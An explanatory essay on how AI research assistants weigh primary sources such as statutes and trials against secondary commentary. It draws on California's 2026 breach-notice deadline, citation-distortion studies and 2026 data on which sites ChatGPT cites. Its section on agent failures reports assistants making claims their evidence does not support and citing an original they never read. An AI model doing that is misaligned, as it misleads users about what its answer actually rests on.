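# How AI research assistants weigh secondary commentary against primary sources

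## What counts as a primary source, and how does an assistant reach one?

An AI research assistant is a program that takes a question, searches the web or a database, reads some of what it finds and writes an answer with citations. A large language model does the reading and writing. Some of the texts the assistant finds are originals, such as statutes, judgments, clinical trial reports and government datasets. Others are accounts of originals, such as law-firm posts, news stories, explainers and marketing pages.

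It often makes no difference whether an answer rests on a primary source or on a secondary account of it, because the account is accurate. Sometimes it matters a great deal, usually because the original has changed since someone wrote the account, or because the writer left out a condition that affects the person asking. For some questions, a good account is better than the original. Telling these cases apart requires fairly exact terms for the kinds of source and an understanding of what an assistant does between the question and the answer.

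### Kinds of source

A primary source is the original record of what someone claims, such as a statute, a judgment, a study report, a dataset, or a body's own statement. A secondary source reports, explains or evaluates primary sources. Secondary sources range from systematic reviews, which gather and appraise all the research on a question by a stated method, to a junior lawyer's blog post. "Commentary" refers to the less formal secondary sources, which explain or summarise an original without a documented method.

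Librarians add a third level, tertiary sources, such as encyclopedias, dictionaries and indexes, which condense primary and secondary sources without adding analysis. The border between secondary and tertiary is blurry, but it matters little for AI assistants, since an encyclopedia entry and a law-firm post are both indirect accounts of the statute.

Each of these labels depends on the claim a source is used to support. A newspaper article about a new law is a secondary source on the law and a primary source on what the newspaper printed. The California Attorney General's *Search Data Security Breaches* page also plays both roles. Its opening paragraph is a secondary source on the state's data breach law, with links to the relevant sections. The list below that paragraph is the official record of breach notices that organisations have filed with the office. One entry shows that Gain Federal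 Credit Union reported on 4 February 2026 a breach dated 20 October 2025. The entry can't prove that the report was late, because the legal deadline runs from when an organisation discovers or learns of a breach, and the list doesn't include that date.

### Law and medicine

In law, primary authority means the texts that state the law itself: constitutions, statutes, regulations, and court decisions. Secondary authority means texts that explain the law, such as treatises, law review articles, and client newsletters. Lawyers also separate binding authority, which a court must follow, from persuasive authority, which it may follow if it finds the reasoning good. Secondary authority is only ever persuasive, but primary authority can be either. For example, a decision of Nevada's supreme court binds lower courts in Nevada, but a California judge is free to ignore it.

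In legal usage, a word-for-word reprint of the law by a private publisher still counts as primary authority, so an assistant doesn't need to find the text on a government server. But some official documents are not law. Committee reports on a bill, for example, come from the legislature but have no legal force, and American legal scholars disagree about how to classify them.

In medicine, sources form something like a chain. Investigators run a trial and publish a report, which is the primary source on what they measured. Reviewers combine many such reports in a systematic review. A professional body reads the reviews and issues a guideline, and a hospital or health website turns the guideline into an explainer for patients. Each document is a secondary source on the ones before it and a primary source on what it adds. A guideline, for example, is a primary source on what the body recommends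 but a secondary source on the evidence behind the recommendation.

Reading the primary source usually settles what the rule is in law, because the text of a statute sets the rule. In medicine, the primary source may be only one small study, and a trial report can easily be wrong about whether a drug works even though it is the original record of the trial.

### A deadline that changed in 2026

For more than twenty years, California's statute set no fixed deadline for businesses to tell people that someone had stolen their data. It required notice "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 446* (2025), an analysis for a June hearing, called this standard vague and blamed it for notices that arrived months or even years late.

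Governor Gavin Newsom signed its replacement, SB 446, on 3 October 2025. GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025), a page on a commercial site that tracks legislation, reprints the text as enacted. The law amends section 1798.82 of the California Civil Code, which applies to individuals and businesses, to require notice "within 30 calendar days of discovery or notification of the data breach". It allows delay for the legitimate needs of law enforcement or for the time a business needs to work out the scope of the breach and restore its systems. A business that has to notify more than 500 residents must also send a sample notice to the Attorney General within 15 calendar days of notifying them.

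The act doesn't say when it takes effect. Most California bills take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them, and the law firm Pillsbury, in a post about the new rule, gives the date as 1 January 2026. The right answer therefore changed on that day from "no fixed deadline" to "30 calendar days, with two grounds for delay".

Many pages did not change when the law did. Klinedinst's *DBN Statutes* (2024), a law firm's summary, still had the old standard in July 2026, but it gives the date of its last update, 28 February 2024, so a careful reader could suspect it was out of date. Di Giacomo's *California Data Breach Notification Law* states that there is "no exact deadline", which was presumably right when he wrote it. The post was online in October 2026, with no date and the label "Key Update".

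Fisher Phillips' *Don't Delay! California Likely to Soon Require Data Breach Notifications* (2025) is a subtler case. The law firm's July 2025 post is mainly about the coming 30-day rule, and an editor's note reports the signing. But a passage beginning "Under current law" describes the old standard, and anyone who sees only that passage will get the wrong answer. The post also mentions signs that the bill's author might remove the delay for working out a breach's scope, but the final act kept that delay.

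Up-to-date commentary can also be wrong. Pillsbury's post gives the right deadline and start date, but its opening summary applies the 30 days to "businesses and government agencies". State agencies come under a different section of the Civil Code, 1798.29, which SB 446 does not amend. The error is small in an otherwise careful post, but it would matter quite a lot to someone who works for a state agency, and they could catch it by reading the act for a minute.

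The original can also mislead. Above its faithful copy of the act, GovBuddy places a short summary that describes the change as meant to "simplify the process and reduce the workload on businesses". Nothing in the act supports that, and the committee's analysis describes a bill to get warnings to consumers faster. The act itself opens with a digest by the legislature's lawyers, which begins by describing "existing law", at that time the old standard. Someone who read only the first paragraph of the official document would get the superseded rule.

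Which primary source to read depends on the question. SB 446 is the primary source for what the legislature did in 2025. For what the law requires on a given day, the primary source is section 1798.82 as it stands on that day, because a later act could have amended the section again.

### From question to citation

The simplest design for such an assistant is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model receives retrieved documents and answers from them. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, points out that the model in this design is passive and works with whatever the retrieval step supplies. RAG systems also commonly split documents into short passages before storing them, so the model could receive the digest's paragraph on "existing law" without the section that replaces it.

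A deep research agent has more freedom. It searches and reads over many steps and then writes a cited report. Zhang and colleagues divide the work into four stages: planning sub-questions, turning each one into search queries, exploring the web, and writing the report.

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the same process to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns the top *k* results, each consisting of a title, a web address and a snippet, which is the short excerpt a search tool shows before anyone opens the page. A fetch returns the content of one page. The agent goes back and forth between the two until it decides to stop, and by then it has collected a pool of evidence *D*. It then produces the report

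*r = f*<sub>θ</sub>(*q, D*)

where *q* is the question and θ stands for the model's parameters, which training has fixed. The formula is very bare, but something useful follows from it. If the original never enters *D*, it can affect the report only through θ, that is, through whatever the model retained from training. For a law that changed recently, that may well be the old version.

Yu and colleagues also recorded where such agents fail. They ran two models, GPT-5-mini and MiroThinker-30B, on about 100 tasks from each of four collections of hard search questions, and ran two deep research systems on 100 report-writing tasks. GPT-5 then read the logs and sorted the failures into types the researchers had defined, with some runs showing several types. The models date from 2025 or early 2026, some are small, and a language model assigned the labels. The counts are therefore better evidence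 of where agents fail than of how often the best assistants at the end of 2026 do.

A poor query can cause an agent to miss the primary source. A user who asks how long they have to tell customers about a hack uses almost none of the statute's vocabulary, which includes phrases like "breach of the security of the system". If the agent searches in the user's words, it will tend to find pages written for such users. It may also fail to check whether the section has changed recently. Poor queries were the most common failure on BrowseComp, the hardest of the four collections, and occurred in 47 of MiroThinker's 100 runs and 41 of GPT-5-mini's.

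The assistant sees only the top *k* search results. It may rely on a result's snippet without opening the page, because the snippet often seems to contain the answer already. A snippet from the state-law chart of another firm, Mintz, correctly gives the 30 days and the start date but breaks off in the middle of the first ground for delay, so a reader who stopped there would miss the second. A snippet from Di Giacomo's post would have been worse, and an assistant couldn't tell from the form of the two snippets which to trust. On BrowseComp, Yu and colleagues found that agents relied on snippets without opening the pages behind them in 20 of GPT-5-mini's runs and 17 of MiroThinker's.

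Even if the agent tries to open the statute, the site may block it. Blocks against automated visitors, such as a CAPTCHA or a "forbidden" error, accounted for 392 of the 4,666 steps that MiroThinker took on BrowseComp, or about 8%. The figure was under 1% on the GAIA collection, so the risk depends heavily on which sites a question leads to. Yu and colleagues saw agents recover from many such errors by trying something else, but that may mean reading a law-firm post that opens at once instead of the statute. An agent can also quit too soon. On the XBench-DS collection, GPT-5-mini stopped before it had enough evidence in 75 of 100 runs, while MiroThinker did so once.

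Next the agent has to weigh what it has read, and it can still favor commentary over an original that it found, opened and read. It needs to notice that Klinedinst and Di Giacomo disagree with the text of SB 446, and that dates explain the disagreement. In the report-writing tasks, Yu and colleagues found that 10 of 100 reports from a system running on GPT-5 failed to address conflicts between sources or relied too heavily on one source, as did 23 of 100 from a system running on a model called Step-3.5-Flash.

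A different risk in writing is that the model fills a gap from memory. The same two systems included claims in their reports that the retrieved evidence did not support, one in 25 cases out of 100 and the other in 80. Many of these claims were probably attempts to complete a required section when the search had found nothing for it.

Finally, the sources an assistant cites may differ from the ones it read. The Pillsbury post gives the exact subsection for the new deadline, 1798.82(a)(2). An assistant that has read only the post can copy that reference and correctly cite the Civil Code without opening it. Someone checking the answer would find a sound citation to the law and couldn't tell from it that the assistant had relied on a law firm's post. Another assistant might read the act but cite the post because it is easier for the user to follow.

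## When is commentary a better source than the original?

Whether an assistant should open the statute or can stop at a law firm's post depends on the claim it is going to make. Most of what people ask about comes down to four kinds of claim:

- what a text says (a business has 30 calendar days to notify people of a breach)
- how courts or practitioners apply it (when a business counts as having "discovered" a breach)
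- what a body of evidence shows (whether a drug works)
- what an interested party says about itself (a security company's account of how fast its product detects intruders)

One question can have several parts, and the best source for one part may be a poor source for another. A business owner who asks "Am I late in telling my customers?" needs the text that sets the deadline and probably also an interpretation of when the period began.

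### How retelling changes a claim

In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a five-sentence letter that reported a low rate of addiction among 39,946 hospital inpatients, about a third of whom had received narcotics. Becker recounted in a *BMJ* editorial that later publications cited it 608 times, mostly as evidence that addiction is rare in patients who get opioids. Canadian researchers found that 491 of the 608 articles did not mention that the patients were in hospital, though the letter said so, according to The Washington Times (2017). The omission mattered because doctors came to use opioids for outpatients and for chronic pain such as bad backs and severe arthritis, as CBS News explained.

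That case is famous because it went so badly. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) estimated the ordinary rate of error by pooling 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 quotations against their sources. A "quotation" here is any claim that a writer attributes to a source, word for word or not. They estimated that 16.9% were wrong in some way and 8.0% seriously wrong, and they found no improvement since the 1980s. A minor error might be "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. One serious error was a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome whose cited sources never mentioned the condition.

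"About one in six" is a rough figure, because the individual studies varied a lot and many of them also counted citing a review instead of the original study as an error. Baethge and Jergas also left out studies of web pages, so the error rate for the explainers an assistant usually reads could be higher or lower.

Errors build up when each account relies on the one before it. Suppose each retelling is accurate 90% of the time, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them later. The chance that a claim is still accurate after *n* retellings is then 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>. If a law firm summarises a statute, a trade magazine summarises the firm's post and a blogger summarises the magazine, the chance that the blog is accurate is 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 73%. Using Baethge and Jergas's overall error rate instead of the assumed 10% lowers this to about 57%. Using their rate for serious errors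 alone gives about 78%.

Errors in real chains probably aren't independent. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) used software to score how closely citing sentences matched the claims they cited, across some 13 million pairs. Accounts of an original paper tended to match it less closely when the citing paper also cited an intermediary that had cited the original, and less closely still when the intermediary's account was poor. Chen and colleagues call this the "telephone effect". A low score can reflect a change of emphasis as well as a mistake, but the result suggests that citing the original doesn't undo the influence of a bad summary.

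The assistant's own answer is one more retelling. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that distortion accumulated when text was passed repeatedly through language models, mostly by translating it back and forth, though tighter prompts reduced the distortion. The arithmetic also ignores that commentary can go out of date. Several accounts of California's breach law were presumably accurate when written but became wrong on 1 January 2026.

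### How a weak claim becomes a fact

Repetition can make a claim look much better supported than it is. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced one belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, through the medical literature. The belief was that β amyloid, a protein with a known role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in patients' muscle fibres and injures them. Greenberg collected every statement of this belief in the English-language papers in PubMed, a large database of medical research, and mapped which papers cited which. The map had 242 papers and 675 citations.

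Of the ten most important papers with experimental data, four supported the belief, all from the same laboratory, and six weakened or contradicted it. Three of those six, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients in total, 28 of whom had no affected fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten.

The claims spread mostly through review articles. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains in which each paper cites the next, and found that 63% of them passed through one review that contained no new data. Some papers also stated as fact that β amyloid appears before the other damage, but cited papers that had only proposed this as a hypothesis. Of the 37 citations for that point, nine were to papers that didn't discuss the timing.

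Greenberg studied a single belief that he picked himself, and he didn't test whether it was true. His study is good evidence of how citation can create unearned confidence, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

The pattern extends beyond one muscle disease. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to the familiar claims that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. Between 60% and 80% of the citation paths ended in documents that had no supporting data or didn't contain the number. About 9% of the paths turned a hedged statement, such as "up to 40%", into an unqualified one.

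### When the original is not enough

Reading an original source is not always enough. Someone who followed the citations in Greenberg's network back to the data would usually have reached one of the four supportive papers. They could have read it carefully, reported it accurately and still come away with the wrong idea of what the evidence showed, because they needed to see all ten papers.

A systematic review is meant to find studies by a stated search method, rather than rely on whichever papers researchers in the field like to cite. Pooling many trials also makes it less likely that chance has produced an apparent benefit or hidden a real one. On whether a drug works, a good review therefore outweighs any single trial in it, even though the trials are the primary sources. Ordinary review articles may not include such a search, so the reviews in Greenberg's network don't count against this.

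Systematic reviews go out of date too. In *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, Jergas and Baethge (2015) put the overall error rate at 25.4%. Their 2025 review gives 16.9%, but most of the difference comes from a change in how they counted quotations. When they reanalyzed the 28 older studies by the new method, they got 17.0%. An assistant that stopped at the 2015 review would report a figure that Jergas and Baethge have since revised, and one that compared the two reviews might wrongly conclude that quotation accuracy had improved.

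Sometimes the original has little data behind it. Puy and colleagues traced the irrigation figures to their most cited source, Aquastat, a database run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Its numbers on irrigated grain covered 47 countries, none of them in Europe or the Americas, and most of the values had been carried forward since 1995. An assistant that found Aquastat still wouldn't know how much of the world's food comes from irrigated land. When Puy and colleagues combined many datasets, they got a range of 18% to 50% for wheat and maize.

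Legal commentary usually adds what happened after the legislature passed a statute. A business can't tell from the words "discovery or notification" in California's statute alone whether its 30 days start when an alarm goes off or when an investigator confirms the break-in. Courts settle such questions over years, and a treatise records how. Relying on a single judgment is also risky, because a higher court may have overruled it. In these cases, commentary is useful largely because it directs readers to other primary sources. For matters of practice, such as what a regulator's staff usually ask for after a breach, there may be no official text, and a practising lawyer's account is about the best source available.

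Under Wikipedia's no original research policy, an original is usually a better source for its own contents than a summary of it. But editors may use a primary source only for plain descriptive statements that any educated person could verify without specialist knowledge, and they need a secondary source for any interpretation. According to its reliable sources guideline, a review article, monograph or textbook is often better than a primary research paper.

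An assistant shouldn't adopt all of this policy. It exists to keep editors' own analysis out of an encyclopedia, but someone asking an assistant about their own data breach wants analysis of their situation. The distinction between reporting a text and interpreting it still applies well to assistants.

### Sources with something to sell

A company's page is the primary source on what the company offers, charges and promises, but it is also advertising. An assistant that always preferred primary sources would rely on the company to say whether its own product works, which is the question on which the company deserves the least trust.

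A reader can confirm that a company's references exist and still be misled by its claims. *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, a study of documents from the industry and others, traced 15 scientific articles through 3,666 documents that used them to support five inaccurate claims. One was that opioids are "rarely" addictive. Another concerned "pseudo-addiction", the idea that patients who seem addicted may really have undertreated pain. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found 224 articles that discussed the concept by 2014. Only 18 contributed to it or questioned it, and none of those tested it empirically.

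### Learning something second-hand

Philosophers call anything one person tells another "testimony", and they disagree about when a hearer can gain knowledge from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the main positions. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't come from testimony. C. A. J. Coady objected in 1992 that people could never establish that testimony is reliable in general, because nobody has time to confirm enough history, medicine and biology personally, and checking one speaker by asking another is circular. Coady prefers the view that a hearer may believe what someone says unless there is reason to doubt it. Critics reply that this would entitle us to believe a random blogger.

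Assistants constantly encounter sources like that blogger. Coady's worry about time also applies much less to them, since an assistant can look up a post's date or compare the post with the statute in seconds. The stricter standard seems right for an assistant, even if it is too strict for a tourist asking a stranger the way to a hotel.

A separate dispute is whether a speaker must know something to pass on knowledge of it. Jennifer Lackey's counterexample is a creationist teacher who teaches human evolution accurately from textbooks. Her pupils seem to learn that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, although she doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it. If Lackey is right, a copywriter who doesn't understand data breach law can still pass on knowledge of the 30-day deadline, as long as something reliable connects the page to the statute.

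Lackey also describes a man so infatuated with a friend that he would believe anything the friend told him. The friend truthfully says that he is moving to Brooklyn. The man believes this, but Lackey argues that he doesn't know it, because no amount of contrary evidence would have stopped him from believing it. An assistant that repeats whatever its top search result contains is in much the same position, even when the result is accurate.

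Lackey argues in *Assertion and Isolated Second-Hand Knowledge* (2011) that a speaker who knows something may still not be entitled to assert it. A doctor who has heard a colleague's diagnosis but not the reasons for it may know what is wrong with the patient, yet seem badly placed to announce it. Bird and Hills disagree in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge* (2024), because scientists divide their labour and so can't avoid making such assertions. Carter and Gordon, in *Norms of Assertion* (2011), think such a speaker lacks understanding rather than knowledge. This seems the most useful explanation for assistants. An assistant that has seen only "30 calendar days" in a snippet can state the deadline correctly, but it has no basis for telling the user whether the need to restore a crashed system would justify a delay.

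### What if the reader gets the original wrong?

Commentary can be a better source than the original when the reader is likely to misunderstand the original. A layperson may mistake the digest at the top of SB 446 for the new law. They may also read "no statistically significant difference" in a trial report as proof that a drug does nothing, when the trial may have been too small to detect an effect. A good commentator would warn them about both mistakes.

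This objection is serious, but it also applies to commentary. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* argues that doctors and members of the public who don't study a narrow topic are less likely to notice misleading statements or plain errors about it. Readers who can't judge the original usually can't judge commentary on it either.

A capable model can follow a statute's cross-references better than most of its users can, so misreading the text is probably a smaller risk than missing information that isn't in it, such as a later amendment, a ruling, or the unusual sense in which specialists use a term. Commentary often supplies this information. This mostly supports reading a commentary as well as the original, which takes an assistant very little effort. If the two disagree, the assistant should look for the cause before siding with either. The assistant has good reason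 to go with the original if the commentary is old. If several careful and recent commentators all read the text differently from the assistant, the assistant has probably missed something.

### A rule for each kind of claim

To establish what a text says, the assistant should rely on the text itself, in the version that applied on the relevant date, and read far enough to catch the definitions and exceptions. If the assistant can't open the text, the next best source is a recent commentary that quotes the passage, and the assistant should tell the user that it relied on commentary.

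For questions about how courts or practitioners apply a text, a recent treatise, a regulator's guidance or a specialist's account is a better starting point than the text itself. The assistant should then read the judgment or guidance behind any point that decides the answer, and check that it has not been overturned or withdrawn.

To find out what a body of evidence shows, the best source is usually the most recent sound systematic review that fits the question, plus a search for large studies published after the review's own search. A single study is the right source for what that study did and found. If no review exists, the assistant should look for studies on both sides and describe the evidence as a handful of studies, even if many other pages repeat their conclusions.

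An interested party's own page is the right source for what that party offers or claims, and the assistant should attribute the claim to the party by name. To judge whether the claim is true, the assistant needs evidence from someone with no stake in the answer. It should open the references on the party's page and also look for studies the party had reason to leave out.

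## What kinds of source do assistants cite today?

Most studies of what assistants cite record which websites an answer linked to, such as fda.gov or Forbes, but rarely check whether the linked page was the original source for the claim. Some of the patterns are still large enough to be informative. In August 2026 ChatGPT cited official sites and companies' own pages more than before, and news, reviews and forums less, though Wikipedia is still its most-cited site. Other assistants cite very different pages.

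The large counts come mainly from firms that sell search-marketing tools, which help companies appear in assistants' answers. These firms benefit when customers believe something important has just changed, and many of them track questions that matter to brands. But they have far more data than academics. Searchable's *ChatGPT's research depth doubled* (2026) draws on about 300,000 ChatGPT answers a day, whereas *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on about 4,200 collected over four months.

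### Rankings from autumn 2026

Ahrefs, another search-marketing firm, publishes a monthly list of the sites ChatGPT cites most across a broad set of US queries. Ong (2026), in *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)*, puts Wikipedia first with 10.1% of citations. The fifty shares add up to 100%, so they cover only citations to those fifty sites, and Wikipedia's share of all citations must be smaller. The list changes quickly. Nine of the fifty sites were new since October, and citations to the second-place site had fallen by 32% in a month.

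Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows*, reported that government health, research and regulator sites had climbed Ahrefs' ranking by October while explainers fell. Southern also reported that most answers to free, logged-out users didn't use search. Those answers depend on what the model retained from training, so the ranking has little to do with what most of those users get.

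Crowe (2026), in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates*, reported that ChatGPT's citations to major publishers had fallen by up to 90% although the publishers' Google rankings held steady. A month earlier, Constantin (2026), in *‘AI is now a decision layer for customers’*, reported a finding by the marketing firm Semrush that ChatGPT cites news more than Gemini or Google's AI search tools do. These findings are compatible, since ChatGPT could cite much less news than it used to and still cite more than its rivals. The 90% figure is for the worst-hit publishers, and the typical one may have lost much less.

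### The change in ChatGPT on 8 August 2026

Searchable found that overnight on 8 August, ChatGPT began restricting many of its searches to a single website, using terms such as "site:fda.gov". These searches rose from 0.2% to 18% of its sub-queries, the searches it writes for itself while preparing an answer. At the same time, the number of pages it showed as consulted rose from 11.6 to 22.5 per answer.

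The page figures come from 266,182 prompts that Searchable ran both in the week before the change and in the five days from 9 August. The number of pages rose for 81.6% of these prompts, so a few outliers can't explain the average. It rose more for shopping questions such as "best X" or "X vs Y" (2.12 times) than for requests for information (1.75 times).

Because the totals grew so much, Searchable reported the change in each kind of site's share as a ratio. A ratio of 1 means the share stayed the same, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled.

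| Kind of site | Change in share of pages consulted | Change in share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions, such as regulators | 1.54 | 1.35 |
| Social media | 1.26 | 0.58 |
| Competitors' pages | 1.14 | 1.09 |
| The tracked brand's own pages | 0.95 | 1.80 |
| Forums | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Review platforms | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Editorial sites | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The change in the number of pages per answer is the ratio times the growth in the total, which was 1.82 for pages consulted and 1.68 for citations. For review platforms, this gives 0.73 × 1.82, or about 1.3, for pages consulted and 0.31 × 1.68, or about 0.5, for citations. Compared with before, ChatGPT apparently consulted about a third more review pages per answer but cited only about half as many.

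Regulators' sites gained a much larger share of the pages ChatGPT consulted. The share from fda.gov, the US drug regulator's site, rose 5.5-fold. Because the total number of pages also grew, ChatGPT consulted the site about ten times as often as before. The share from nist.gov, the US standards institute's site, rose 5.0-fold, and the share from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's site rose 4.6-fold. Forbes fell to 47% of its earlier share, and the technology review site TechRadar fell to 27%.

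Not every site that hosts primary sources gained share. ScienceDirect, which hosts journal articles, fell to 68% of its earlier share. Wikipedia fell to 56% of its earlier share but still led Ahrefs' ranking three months later. One likely reason is that Ahrefs uses a broader set of questions.

Brands' own pages gained the most citations. Searchable looked at 1,665 brands and found that, for 85.9% of them, ChatGPT cited the brand's own site more often than before. Peec AI, another marketing firm, found something similar for questions from people looking to buy. Listicles, such as "The 10 best laptops", fell from 15.47% to 8.19% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved, while product pages rose to 16.39%. Nearly all of those product pages were on the maker's or brand's site.

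ChatGPT's shift from listicles to manufacturers' pages is an improvement for some claims but not others. Dell's page is the right source for a Dell laptop's memory and price, but not for whether it is better than a rival's. Many listicle publishers earn commission on the products they recommend, so the sources ChatGPT dropped often had a financial interest too.

### How much of the change was real?

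Searchable couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had started doing more research or only showing more of it. The lists of pages and sub-queries come from a panel where ChatGPT displays its research. If OpenAI had only put more into that panel, the recorded number of pages consulted would have jumped in the same way. The citation figures don't have this problem, because Searchable took them from the text of the answers.

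Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, reported that a second firm, Promptwatch, saw the same jump on the same day, to between 16% and 17% of sub-queries. The jump is therefore unlikely to be one firm's error, but Promptwatch also tracks ChatGPT's consumer product, so its figures don't settle the question either.

The timing suggests a change of model. On 6 August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) had announced an update to make the model for paying users "more reliable with facts" and a new default model for free users, GPT-5.6 Luna. Peec AI had already examined Luna in July and found that about 43% of its sub-queries were restricted to named sites, compared with 0.004% for ChatGPT 5.5.

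Dejan (2026), a search-marketing firm, recorded 196,692 searches that OpenAI's models made through the API, the interface that programmers use. It found no jump in site searches on 8 August, and only 0.14% of the August searches named a site. But Dejan's August runs all used GPT-5.5, so they couldn't have picked up a change that came with GPT-5.6. They slightly support Searchable's finding, because the API returns the search strings as the model issues them, and GPT-5.5 almost never restricted a search to one site. The low figure for ChatGPT before August was therefore probably genuine, and the rise in site searches was probably a real change in how it searches.

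The doubling of pages is less certain. Jiang and colleagues read the data that ChatGPT's server streams to the browser, which contains more than the finished answer. They found that between March and July, GPT-5.5 in its fast "Instant" mode retrieved about 23 main pages per answer and used more than one query in 31% of answers. Searchable's figures for the days before the change are 11.6 pages and 2%. The two studies used different questions and counted pages differently, which may explain the gap, but it is also roughly what one would expect if the panel used to leave out part of ChatGPT's research. My best guess is that ChatGPT did more research after 8 August, but not twice as much.

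ChatGPT's slower mode already searched this way. In Jiang and colleagues' data, GPT-5.4 Thinking restricted 25% of its queries to a specific site in the first round of searching and 55% in later rounds. In August, OpenAI may simply have extended the same method to everyday answers. Its motive isn't clear. A search consultant writing in Search Engine Journal thinks the purpose is to keep spam and low-quality pages out of the results, which is plausible but a guess.

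Six days after the change, Reddit went from appearing in 12.6% of ChatGPT's answers to 1.7% in about two days, according to Searchable. ChatGPT mentioned Reddit in its searches only 25% less often, but it read 87% fewer Reddit pages. Searchable took this as a sign that ChatGPT had lost access to the site, since a decision to trust Reddit less would presumably have cut the searches too. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reported a similar drop in Promptwatch's data, though Promptwatch warned that a fault in data collection could have contributed. If Searchable is right, this large change in what ChatGPT cites resulted from lost access rather than from how it judges sources.

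### Other assistants

Academic studies suggest that findings about ChatGPT can't be carried over to other assistants. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) recorded the pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity cited on 6 June. Of 528 different pages, 509 were cited by only one of the four, and none were cited by all of them. When the study counted sites instead of pages, 89% were still cited by only one.

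Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) give the most detailed count for Google in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, a study of the summaries that Google places above its search results. They ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026, got 7,583 overviews and collected the 61,212 references in them. YouTube was the most-cited site with 5.5% of references, followed by Wikipedia (4.4%), Facebook (3.7%), Instagram (3.7%) and USA Today (2.8%). More than a third of the overviews were about sports and only 280 were about law and government, so someone asking about a statute may well see a different mix.

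Xu and colleagues also compared the credibility of these sites with that of the ordinary results on the same page, using an index that combines ratings of news sites into a score between 0 and 1. The overviews' references averaged 0.73 and the ordinary results 0.61. An earlier study had found that the overviews cited less credible sites than ordinary search did, but it sorted sites into broad classes, which can put a careful newspaper and a partisan one together. The index in the newer study, however, covered only 60% of the overviews' references, and many of the missing ones were social platforms and brands' sites.

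Some assistants favour their owners' sites. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, gave 24.4% of its citations to Baidu's sites, nearly 14 times the study's baseline. ByteDance's Doubao gave 25.9% to ByteDance's sites. Google may have a similar tendency. Ahrefs' list *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in Google AI Mode (November 2026)* (Ong, 2026) ranks google.com first in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, with 23.4% of citations. These patterns have no obvious connection to which site holds the original source.

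Even one company's products can cite different sources. Researchers often test models through the API because it is easier to automate than a chat window. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) put the same prompts to a chat interface and an API, and on one set of questions only 4% of the cited pages came up in both. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, found that GPT-5.4-mini searched in only half of its API requests and cited 31 sites in the whole audit, while ChatGPT cited 641 in English alone. The API versions of Google's and Perplexity's assistants were much closer to those companies' chat products, so the problem may be mostly with OpenAI's API.

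Repeating a question also changes the sources. Jiang and colleagues asked ChatGPT each of 80 questions 20 times. With GPT-5.5 Instant, 44.5% of the pages retrieved for a question appeared in only one of the 20 runs. The sites varied less than the pages, but a single answer is still weak evidence of what ChatGPT usually cites.

### What a count of websites can't show

In August 2026, ChatGPT cited nih.gov, the site of the US National Institutes of Health, for 43% of the health prompts tracked in BrightEdge's *YMYL Authority* (2026). The site hosts both abstracts and full texts of millions of studies and leaflets that explain diseases to patients. A link to either kind of source counts as a citation of nih.gov, so the 43% doesn't measure how often ChatGPT cited medical research.

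Many of the sites that gained in August have the same problem. The FDA publishes both approval decisions and consumer advice. Justia, whose share of consulted pages rose 4.1-fold, hosts statutes and judgments alongside plain-language guides to the law. Most of the original documents on sec.gov, the US securities regulator's site, are filings that companies wrote about themselves, so a citation to the site may rest on an interested party's account.

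Sorting cited pages by type is better than sorting sites. In 2025, Ahrefs did this for the 1,000 pages that ChatGPT cited most. Wikipedia made up 29.7% of them, home and landing pages 23.8%, and explainers, how-to guides and other educational pages 19.4%. Much of this is commentary and reference material, but the list has no category for statutes or studies. It also leaves out pages that ChatGPT cited only occasionally, and an assistant that answers narrow legal questions well would cite many such pages.

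The same page can be a primary source for one claim and commentary for another, so even a perfect list of page types wouldn't show how often assistants cite primary sources. To measure this, researchers would have to sample claims from answers, identify the primary source for each, and check whether the citation leads to it. This is slow and requires people who know the field, which is probably why firms count domains instead.

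### How research benchmarks grade sources

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, graded the cited pages themselves. They put 100 questions to 12 systems, including language models, AI search tools and ordinary Google search, and collected 3,996 sources. A language model then gave each page between 1 and 5 points on eight measures:

- relevance to the question
- factual accuracy
- neutrality
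- freshness
- a named and qualified author
- a transparent owner
- the reputation of the site
- a clear layout

The first three count one and a half times as much as the others. If *R*, *A* and *N* are the scores for relevance, accuracy and neutrality, and *M* is the sum of the other five, the overall score out of 100 is

*S* = 100 × (1.5(*R* + *A* + *N*) + *M*) / 47.5

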